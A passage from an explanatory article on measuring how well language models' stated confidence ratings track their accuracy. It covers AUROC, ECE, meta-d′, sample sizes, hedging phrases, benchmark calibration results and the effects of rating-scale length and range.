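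Neither AUROC nor ECE shows whether confidence depends on the answer given. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, one estimator's confidence was based only on each question's true difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same confidence. It still had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, because easy questions have more correct answers. Such ratings might be good enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but they can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question.

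### Allowing for how hard the task is

AUROC also tends to rise when the task gets easier. In Rahnev's data it rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest, and gamma rose even more. Two models with different accuracy can therefore differ in AUROC even if neither is better at judging its own answers. Psychologists developed meta-d′ to separate this ability from accuracy on the task.

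The method starts from *signal detection theory*, a model of how a judge tells two kinds of things apart. Each claim gives rise to an internal signal, which tends to be stronger for true claims than for false ones. The signals for true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge says "true" when the signal is above some cutoff, and is more confident the further the signal lies from the cutoff. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and it measures how well the judge tells true claims from false ones:

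d′ = z(share of true claims judged true) − z(share of false claims judged true)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater, whose confidence used all the information behind its verdicts, would have needed to produce the observed ratings. It can be calculated because an ideal rater's d′ predicts how its ratings relate to correctness. Software estimates meta-d′ by trying values until the predicted ratings fit the observed ones as closely as possible. The ratio meta-d′ ÷ d′, often written M-ratio, measures how much of the available information reached the ratings. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between verdict and rating. The ratio can also exceed 1, which, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), means the confidence draws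 on information beyond what drove the verdict.

The table of 700 verdicts doesn't show which claims were true, so estimating d′ requires extra assumptions. If half the claims were true and the model was equally accurate on true and false claims, it judged 77.4% of the true claims and 22.6% of the false ones to be true, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. If the ratings also followed the same pattern for both verdicts, meta-d′ is roughly 1.15, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is about three quarters. The model would then be losing about a quarter of its evidence when it turns a verdict into a rating.

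Correcting for difficulty can reverse a comparison. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models two-choice tasks and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio when corrected for difficulty. DeepSeek's higher AUROC came from the easier task, and Mistral made better use of the evidence it had.

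The ratio can take extreme values when d′ is close to zero, because d′ is the denominator. In Rahnev's data, the ratio still fell slightly as tasks got easier and rose somewhat with average confidence. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect. The ratio also does not measure calibration, since a model can make full use of its evidence while its stated confidence is 20 points too high.

A more basic limit is that meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, so it suits true-or-false verdicts but not open questions. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that with open questions, an analyst can compute d′ only from the same table of ratings and correctness that gives meta-d′, which forces the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of the paper used the ratio on open trivia questions, and Cacioli withdrew those results.

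Some published figures labelled meta-d′ measure something else. Dai and Wang give the formula z(share of correct answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence). Fleming and Lau call this quantity "type 2 d′" and advise against it, because it assumes that the signals behind correct and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. That assumption can't hold if the signals for true and false claims themselves form such curves. Dai and Wang's question sets also include four-choice and open mathematics questions, so their ratios aren't comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean.

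For tasks with more than two answers, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the ratings remove. It is 0 if the ratings provide no information about correctness and 1 if they fully determine it. For the 700 verdicts it is about 0.06, although the AUROC is 0.67. The ratings remove little uncertainty because even a verdict rated 7 is wrong one time in ten, and someone who knows the overall accuracy already expects most verdicts to be right. Like AUROC, the measure doesn't require converting ratings to probabilities. But it ignores the order of the ratings, so a model that gave low ratings to all its correct answers and high ratings to all its wrong ones would still score 1.

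### How many answers each rating needs

All these measures are estimates from a limited number of answers, and the number of answers at each rating matters as much as the total. The table gives 95% confidence intervals (Wilson intervals) for the accuracy at each rating in the example.

| Rating | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
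| 3 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| 4 | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47–71% |
| 5 | 105 of 150 | 70% | 62–77% |
| 6 | 200 of 250 | 80% | 75–84% |
| 7 | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |

Ten verdicts are too few to pin down the accuracy at rating 1, which could be far below chance or higher than the 70% observed at rating 5. But five of the ten were right, which rules out the zero-based reading of that rating, under which none could be. The result is compatible with the chance-based reading and with many others. The 60 verdicts at rating 4 are enough to count against the chance-based figure of 75%, but not against the zero-based figure of 50%. Under both readings, rating 7 means 100% accuracy, so the 20 mistakes there refute both.

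An interval of about 10 points either side of 50% takes roughly 96 answers, and 5 points either side takes about 385. The model in the example gives a rating of 1 only once in 70 verdicts, so collecting 96 such ratings would take about 6,700 verdicts. Merging ratings 1 to 3 takes fewer verdicts. The merged group has 21 correct out of 40, with an interval of 37% to 67%, but merging hides whether the model uses 1 and 3 differently. Another option is to add harder claims to the test so that the model gives more low ratings, but overall accuracy and AUROC then describe the new mix of claims and may not apply to the ones users ask about.

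Small groups also push ECE upwards. If a rating really means 50% and a test includes ten answers at that rating, the share correct will miss 50% by about 12 points on average through luck alone. ECE counts misses in either direction as errors, so even a perfectly calibrated model will almost never score zero. *Bootstrapping* gives a sense of this noise. The analyst draws many new samples from the answers at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. Wang and colleagues use 100 such samples for their intervals. The resampled scores are also biased upwards, so it helps to compare the results with simulated answers from a perfectly calibrated model.

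Measures that pool all the answers are steadier. The AUROC of 0.67 in the example has an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.72. Meta-d′ needs more data, especially when a model is rarely wrong. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 sentences for two of their tasks and 20,000 for the easiest. Studies of people need less data. Rahnev computed each person's scores from two halves of the data, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.42 when based on 50 answers, but 0.86 when based on 100.

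The intervals above also assume that the answers are independent. Ten ratings of ten different claims meet that condition better than ten ratings of the same claim. More answers don't help if the marking is wrong. Cacioli's automatic marking program failed to recognise 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it missed correct answers inside longer sentences. Correcting this moved Mistral-7B from first to third among the four models, ranked by how informative their confidence was.

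### Scoring a neutral verdict

Every measure described so far works only for verdicts that are right or wrong. When a model rates the Rome claim on the two-sided scale, a rating of 5 is right and 3 is wrong, but 4, the neutral midpoint, is neither.

Any rule for scoring neutral answers is arbitrary, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model rates 100 claims on a scale whose neutral midpoint is 4. It answers 4 for 40 of them and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is 90% if the analyst drops the neutral answers, 54% if they count as wrong and 74% if they count as half right. Dropping them also rewards a model for answering 4 whenever a claim looks difficult.

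Every rating can be read as a probability that the *claim is true*, so the test should score that probability instead of the probability that the verdict is correct. If the scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, 1 means 0%, 4 means 50% and 7 means 100%. The neutral answers are well calibrated if about half of the claims rated 4 are true, for example 21 of the 40. In the Brier score, c becomes 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Each 4 then gets a penalty of 0.25, while a certain answer gets 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

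Wang and colleagues score radiologists by treating a phrase such as "likely pneumonia" in an X-ray report as a probability that the patient has the disease, and using a more detailed CT scan to determine whether the patient has it. This way, they don't have to decide whether "maybe" was a correct diagnosis.

The same method works for the two-step format. A verdict of "true" with 80% confidence gives the claim an 80% chance of being true, and "false" with 80% confidence gives it a 20% chance. This makes the two formats comparable and can expose errors that scoring verdicts would hide. Suppose a model is always 80% confident, says "true" and "false" equally often, and is right 70% of the time when it says "true" and 90% of the time when it says "false". It is right 80% of the time overall, so its verdicts look perfectly calibrated. But the claims it gives an 80% chance are true 70% of the time,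 and the claims it gives a 20% chance are true 10% of the time, so it overestimates the chance of truth by 10 points in both groups.

The analyst is still assuming that the points on the scale are evenly spaced and that the model uses 4 to mean a 50% chance that the claim is true. The result also depends on the mix of true and false claims in the test. If 70% of the claims are true and the model answers 4 whenever it cannot tell, perhaps about 70% of its neutral answers will fall on true claims. The model will then seem to underestimate how likely those claims are to be true, although it had no information about how the researchers chose them.

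When the analyst scores claims instead of verdicts, AUROC also becomes the chance that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one, so it measures knowledge of the subject as well as the quality of the confidence. If half of Ana's 100 claims were true and she made mistakes equally often on true and false claims, her constant "60% sure" would become 60% for every claim she judged true and 40% for every claim she judged false. Her AUROC would be 0.95 for separating true claims from false ones, but 0.50 for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

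## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Early results on stated confidence were encouraging. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, and the figures roughly matched its accuracy. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could judge fairly accurately what they knew, though one of their measures was a token probability rather than a stated rating: the probability a model gave to the word "true" when asked about its own answer. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that chatbots' stated percentages could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested a range of models and prompts and found widespread overconfidence, with most ratings between 80% and 100%, according to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026). *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*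 (2026) adds that those ratings were a poor guide to individual answers. Later studies have mostly confirmed the overconfidence, but they disagree about how well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this varies with the task, the model and the way of asking. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports one of the weakest results. Ten open models estimated their accuracy before answering factual questions, and the estimates had almost no correlation with their actual accuracy until the researchers trained the models for the task.

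### Calibration on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) provides recent calibration figures for leading models. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built this set of 2,500 expert-level questions with nearly 1,000 contributors, and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A model gives a final answer and a confidence for each question, and a second model marks the answer. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

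RMS calibration error = √(sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (accuracy − confidence)²)

Squaring gives wide gaps more weight, so for the same groups this figure is never below the expected calibration error (ECE).

The table below combines results from the leaderboard after its September 2026 update with older results. The August 2025 row comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the February 2026 rows come from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

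| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Most accurate model | 25.3% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| After September 2026 update | Most accurate model | 54.8% | 39 |
| After September 2026 update | Second | 46.5% | 20 |
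| After September 2026 update | Third | 46.4% | 51 |

When HLE first appeared, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. Better accuracy could account for much of the drop in calibration error since then. A model that always says it is "90% sure" has an error of 85 points if 5% of its answers are right, and 40 points if half are.

Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because the second and third models in the latest results were right equally often but had very different RMS errors. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its RMS error, so the second model's confidence averaged at most 67%. The third model's error was 51 points, the same as if it had claimed 97% confidence in every answer. Its ratings would mislead a user who took them at face value far more than the second model's would.

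These errors are probably larger than a user would see with everyday claims. HLE's reviewers considered only questions that had stumped several leading models, which favours questions that models get wrong with confidence. Michael and colleagues also found that overconfidence was greatest on hard tasks. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and HLE's organisers partly replicated this. When HLE's answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one counts as overconfident.

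### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Ratings with large calibration errors can still discriminate well. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination, but not calibration, in 33 models in March and April 2026. The models ranged from the leading systems of the time to Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each model answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and rated its confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain").

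The average AUROC was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 0.81, and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50, no better than chance. The scores are fairly repeatable. For the 20 models that also answered a second sample of MMLU questions, AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88.

Ratings can rank answers this well and still cluster near the top of the scale. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) found that the median model rated 91% of its answers at 90 or above. Cacioli also tested whether a user could sort answers with a fixed threshold. A threshold fails this screen if, allowing for chance, at least 95% of a model's errors are rated at or above it or at least half of the correct answers are rated below it. To pass, the split must also be measurably related to correctness.

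With the threshold at 50, the midpoint of the scale, 24 of the 33 models failed because they rated almost all their errors above it. At 90 or 95, 28 or 29 models passed. At 100, most failed again, because they rated most of their correct answers below it. A model can pass even if its ratings barely separate correct answers from errors. For example, Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

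These results are more mixed than Cacioli's April 2026 claim, in the study that tried to train better ratings into Gemma 3 4B, that signal detection measures had shown uninformative ratings in seven "frontier" models, all of which failed an earlier version of the screen. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), the seven-model study from that month, tested small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On 524 trivia questions, an average of 92% of their ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. All seven failed the screen, but it used only a threshold of 50, at which most of the 33 models also fail. Their AUROCs, from 0.53 to 0.68, are better evidence than these failures that small models' ratings are less informative.

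*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* compared 17 models from five series. The larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their correct inferences from their incorrect ones. In some series, the smallest models were best at telling them apart.

Newer models often have higher AUROCs. This may be because they are less confident in their mistakes, or because they no longer make the mistakes that older models were confident about. To separate these effects, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and looked at its successor's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of the 80 such errors by Opus 4.1, and its confidence in the rest was about 8 points lower. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the 321 such errors by Gemma 3 27B, but its confidence in the rest was less than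 3 points lower. Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 mainly because the newer model made fewer confident mistakes.

Discrimination also depends on the subject. Across the 33 models, it was best for applied professional questions, such as those on law and medicine (AUROC 0.75), and worst for formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66 each). Models were least accurate on the professional questions, so easier questions don't explain the better discrimination. Similarly, token probabilities were least informative about science and technology in four small models that Cacioli had tested earlier. These are averages across models, and the results for individual models by subject were too noisy to rely on.

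A model whose numeric ratings are informative may still fail when it has to express confidence in another way. Cacioli gave 20 of the models 452 two-option questions and had them decide after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek-R1's numeric ratings on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77, but it withdrew 95% of its correct answers in this test, which made its decisions useless as a filter. Gemma 3 12B showed the opposite pattern, with decisions that tracked correctness and ratings that barely did. Across the 20 models, success on the two tests was unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.07). The tests also used different questions, so the response format may not be the only cause.

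Software can also produce ratings that no model gave. In the first version of the Atlas, the program that read GPT-oss-120B's replies entered 50, the midpoint, whenever it couldn't find a rating. This happened 980 times in 1,500, so the model seemed to choose 50 for most questions. Its AUROC was 0.53 with those entries and 0.80 after Cacioli removed them, although the remaining 518 answers are not a random sample.

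### Evidence from short scales

None of these tests used a seven-point scale of certainty, so they provide no direct evidence about the 1-to-7 ratings in the Rome example. The closest are Servajean and Servajean's test, which used five points, and Lenz Research's, which used ten. Ratings in the Lenz test clustered near the top, as they do on the longer scale.

Results from 0-to-100 scales may also apply to 1-to-7 scales, because models use few of the available points. Cacioli cites Dai and Wang's finding that three round numbers made up more than 78% of ratings on a 0-to-100 scale. In practice, a model rating out of 100 therefore uses only a handful of positions, though these may not correspond to the points it would use on a 1-to-7 scale.

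Cacioli's study of seven small models also tested a scale of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time with this scale, compared with 59% to 76% when asked for a percentage. The prompt asked models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without first asking for an answer, which may explain the drop and makes the result weak evidence about ten-point scales in general.

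### What certainty phrases are worth

Models that aren't asked for a number often express confidence in words, such as "fairly certain". Researchers can count how often answers containing such a phrase are right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, or about 65% of the time. Because there were so few answers, the 95% interval is wide, from 47% to 79%.

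The researchers then used each phrase's measured accuracy as the confidence for new answers that contained it. On new questions from the same set, the ECE averaged 8 percentage points. On questions from the other sets it averaged 18, about the same as the 17 points for percentages the models stated themselves. The researchers had set the phrases' values using earlier answers but took the percentages at face value, which gave the phrases an advantage that disappeared on the other sets.

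The accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence phrase tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on each set of questions (average correlation 0.76). When the questions were harder, the models kept using their phrases and were wrong more often. If "fairly certain" had a fixed meaning, a model would use it less often on harder questions, and the answers that still carried it would be right as often as before.

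Even the order of the phrases changed from one set of questions to another. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's phrases by accuracy on each set and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere, and the most consistent model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. A reader therefore can't assume that, on a new subject, answers marked with the stronger of two phrases are right more often. More accurate models were more consistent, which suggests that newer ones may do better, but seven models are too few to be sure.

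Liu and colleagues also fault the models for seldom using phrases that signal very low confidence. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had a common phrase whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, though, it is sensible to avoid such phrases, because a model that assigns its answer a 10% chance of being right should give the other answer instead.

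### How people read a model's hedges

How often a model is right when it uses a phrase doesn't show how confident the phrase sounds to readers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) studied how people interpret *hedges*, phrases such as "probably" or "I am not entirely sure" that soften a claim. They had four leading models write answers at five levels of confidence, and paid people online to rate how confident 10,000 of those answers sounded, from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task.

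The human ratings look more uniform than they were. Five people rated each answer, giving 50,000 ratings, but the researchers kept only the 12,762 that fell within one standard deviation of a reference average for the intended level of confidence. This removed ratings from careless raters, and probably also from careful ones who understood a phrase differently.

The researchers asked models three sets of factual questions, with a prompt that told them to hedge when unsure, and used the small model to score the hedges. The table compares these scores with the confidence the answering models stated as numbers.

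| Model | Questions | ECE, hedges | ECE, numbers | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-mini | NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-oss-120B | SimpleQA | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-oss-120B | NQ-Open | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-oss-120B | PopQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

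On NQ-Open and PopQA, the confidence people read into the models' hedges matched accuracy more closely than the models' numerical confidence did, but the numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where GPT-5-mini gets only about 20% right, the hedges also had the larger calibration error. Without the instruction to hedge, calibration was worse in all six cases, with GPT-5-mini's error on SimpleQA, for example, rising from 0.34 to 0.48. A chatbot's ordinary prose therefore sounds more confident than its accuracy warrants, even to readers who interpret hedges as most people do. The AUROC figures count refusals to answer as zero confidence and the ECE figures exclude them, so the two don't cover exactly the same replies.

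### Whether ratings survive rewording

A rating should not change because someone asks for it in different words. Xia and colleagues, in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with nine models and five ways of estimating confidence, one of which was to ask for it. They kept the answer the same, varied the prompt without changing its meaning, and calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores for each answer:

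robustness = 1 − average standard deviation across prompts

Methods with good calibration or discrimination often failed one of the new tests. Some gave a different confidence rating when the prompt changed, and others gave much the same rating when the answer changed. Both tests are needed because a model that reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly robust to prompt changes. In the researchers' simulation, a forecaster who always gave 50% scored 1 for stability across equivalent answers and 0 for sensitivity to different ones.

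Larger changes to the prompt can determine whether ratings are usable. Cacioli reanalysed published ratings from 11 older models on 10 question sets, collected with 17 prompting methods. Depending on the method, between 19% and 60% of the combinations of model and question set failed the screen at a threshold of 90.

Confidence ratings can change between runs even when the wording stays the same. Cacioli gave GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the same 598 questions with the same prompt three months apart. Whether its answer was right or wrong matched across the two runs for 98.5% of the questions, but its confidence ratings correlated at only 0.71. Studies of rewording need a repeat run like this to separate the effect of the wording from changes that would have happened anyway.

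### When the ratings are useful

Stated confidence is useful mainly for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct, and the best models reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on this task. The ratings are easy to collect and require no access to the model's internals. A user who can check only some of the answers will find more errors by starting with the lowest-rated ones than by choosing at random.

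The case against confidence ratings is that most of them are nearly identical. Cacioli argues that if a model gives almost every answer the top rating, no later rescaling can separate those answers. How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right and rates 970 of them 100. Even if the other 30 answers are all wrong, 370 errors still have the top rating, and the AUROC is only 0.54. Now suppose a stronger model gets 900 right and rates 910 of its answers at 90 or above. Its ratings are also concentrated at the top of the scale, but the 90 answers rated lower could in principle include 90 of its 100 errors.

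Crowding is therefore most harmful when a model makes many more mistakes than it gives low ratings, as Cacioli's seven small models did on trivia. The best models on MMLU give enough low ratings to cover most of their errors, though some of those ratings go to correct answers. Users can sort these models' answers by rating if they set a high threshold, usually around 90 or 95, because nearly every answer would pass a threshold of 50. They also need to have tested the threshold with the same prompt on the same kind of question.

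Such a test needs enough wrong answers, and accurate models give few. Cacioli calculates that at least 35 errors are needed to establish that a model stays confident when it is wrong, even if every error has a high confidence rating. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 700 questions to make 35 errors.

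## How the number of points and the range change the ratings

Dai and Wang tried two changes to the scale that might help when most ratings fall between 90 and 100. One was a shorter scale, which has fewer points for a model to leave unused. The other was a scale that starts at 60, which gives more room to the part of the range that models do use.

They tested six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence with a whole number. The prompt always described the lowest number as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty", so only the numbers changed. The comparison of scale lengths also included a seventh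 model, Llama-3-8B. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scale lengths, so differences in the answers don't explain differences in the ratings.

### A few round numbers

On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and three numbers made up most of the ratings:

| Model | Commonest rating | Share of answers | Accuracy at that rating | Accuracy overall | Share of top three ratings |
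|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% | 90% |

Accuracy at the most common rating was 10 to 29 points below that rating and only 1 to 4 points above the model's overall accuracy. A user therefore learns almost nothing about a particular answer from that rating.

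The preference for round numbers is already present in the token probabilities. In Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, multiples of five had more than 92% of the probability among the most likely ratings. Random sampling doesn't remove the preference. At a standard sampling setting, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often such numbers appear in training text, which is plausible, but they didn't examine any training text.

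### Five scale lengths

Dai and Wang's main measure is the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which should show how much of the available evidence the rating reflects. The ratios below are averages over seven models, and the expected calibration errors (ECE) are averages over the six main ones.

| Scale | Number of points | Meta-d′ ÷ d′ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
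| 0–20 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Every model had its highest ratio on the 0–20 scale and its lowest on the 0–5 scale. The ratio was higher on 0–20 than on 0–100 by between 0.03 (GPT-5.2) and 0.08 (Llama-3-8B). For GPT-5.2, the difference stayed at 0.03 when the researchers sampled ratings at random, told the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, or reversed the labels at the two ends of the scale.

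The models also spread their ratings more widely on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ratings were about as varied as if it had used three points equally often on 0–100 and seven on 0–20. The share of multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%, but this could happen without the model making finer distinctions, because 90 and 95 out of 100 are equivalent to 18 and 19 out of 20, which aren't multiples of five.

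### How strong is the case for 0–20?

Part of the advantage may come from the way Dai and Wang scored the ratings. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as high confidence if it was above 0.9 or, in a second version, above 0.95. The cutoffs pick out different points on each scale:

| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
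| 0–20 | 19, 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer. On 0–20 it can give a rating of 19, which counts as high at the first cutoff, 0.9. On 0–10 it has to choose between 9, which counts as low, and 10, which is also the rating for complete certainty. The 0.9 cutoff therefore splits the answers in different places on the two scales. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer at that cutoff, since 19 out of 20 and 95 out of 100 both count as high. The results tables don't show which cutoff the researchers used.

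Moving the cutoff for high confidence can change meta-d′ by as much as changing the scale did. In the earlier example of 700 verdicts rated from 1 to 7, the formula that Dai and Wang print for meta-d′ gives 0.71 if only 7 counts as high confidence, 0.67 if 6 and 7 do, and 0.65 if 5, 6 and 7 do. The result varies by about 10% even though the ratings are the same. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the models' meta-d′ by 2% to 10%.

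The standard, fitted version of meta-d′ avoids this problem because it uses every point on the scale. The formula printed by Dai and Wang uses a single split into high and low. Their formula for d′ has the same form with a different cutoff, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would compare two ways of splitting the same ratings instead of comparing the ratings with performance on the task. Dai and Wang also mention steps from the standard method, so it is unclear how they calculated their results.

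ECE needs no cutoff for high confidence, and it was also lowest on 0–20. But most of that advantage depends on how the analyst groups the ratings. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.028 lower on 0–20 than on 0–100 with groups of equal width, but only 0.003 lower with groups holding equal numbers of answers. The same happened with Llama 4 Maverick. AUROC would be a better test because it needs neither cutoffs nor groups, but the study reports it only for 0–100.

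Some of those AUROC figures conflict with the study's accuracy figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its top rating, 100, to 68% of its answers, and those were correct hardly more often than the rest. The accuracy figures for the three question sets imply that about 60% of its wrong answers were rated 100, and no correct answer can outrank those. Even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could be at most about 0.62, but the study reports 0.79. Qwen3-30B's AUROC could likewise be at most about 0.69, but the reported value is 0.74. Either the accuracy figures or the AUROCs must be wrong, so differences of a few hundredths between scales deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

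The 0–20 scale is still reasonable to try, since it takes no extra work and no model did worse with it. The study is less useful for judging the 1-to-7 scale from the Rome example, because it tested no seven-point scale. The closest scales in length, 0–5 and 0–10, both scored below 0–20, but they are also the ones where the choice of cutoff matters most.

### Unusual ranges

Raising the bottom of the scale gave the models more room to express high confidence, but their ratings did not spread out. A scale from 20 to 100 worked about as well as 0–100, but with a scale from 60 to 100 the ratio fell for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about three on the 60–100 scale.

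The rescaling probably exaggerates the damage, because a rating of 95 on the 60–100 scale becomes 0.875 and no longer counts as high. If a model kept giving 95 whenever its confidence was 95%, many of its answers would move from the high group to the low one, though the model would also not be following the prompt's definition of the scale.

Ranges with unusual endpoints caused more problems. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range, depending on the model. Only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five, but these made up at least 58% of each model's ratings. The ratio fell to between 0.40 and 0.72. Even a scale from 0 to 97 lowered the ratio slightly for every model, which suggests that 100 has a special role as the number for certainty.

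LLM judges also tend to choose familiar numbers when they grade quality. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on many ranges. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 to 58% of the answers. That score converts to only 80 out of 100, whereas its most common score on a 0–5 scale was the maximum. As a result, after conversion to a 100-point scale, 82% of its scores on 6.2–7.2 were more than 10 points away from the scores it gave on 0–100. A range of 1.3 to 2.04 looks just as strange, but only 12% of scores differed that much, because the judge's most common score, 2.0, is close to the maximum.

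Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 range fell from 65% to 3%. On open-ended requests, where it is less clear what deserves full marks, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

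Changing the range affects some judges much more than others. When the range changed from 0–5 to an awkward 0.74–1.48, 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 13% of GPT-5.4's and 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Switching between ordinary ranges is safer but can still change scores. When GPT-5-mini switched from 0–5 to 0–100, 5% of its scores for mathematics answers and 24% of its scores for following instructions moved by more than 10 points.

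### Agreement with human grades

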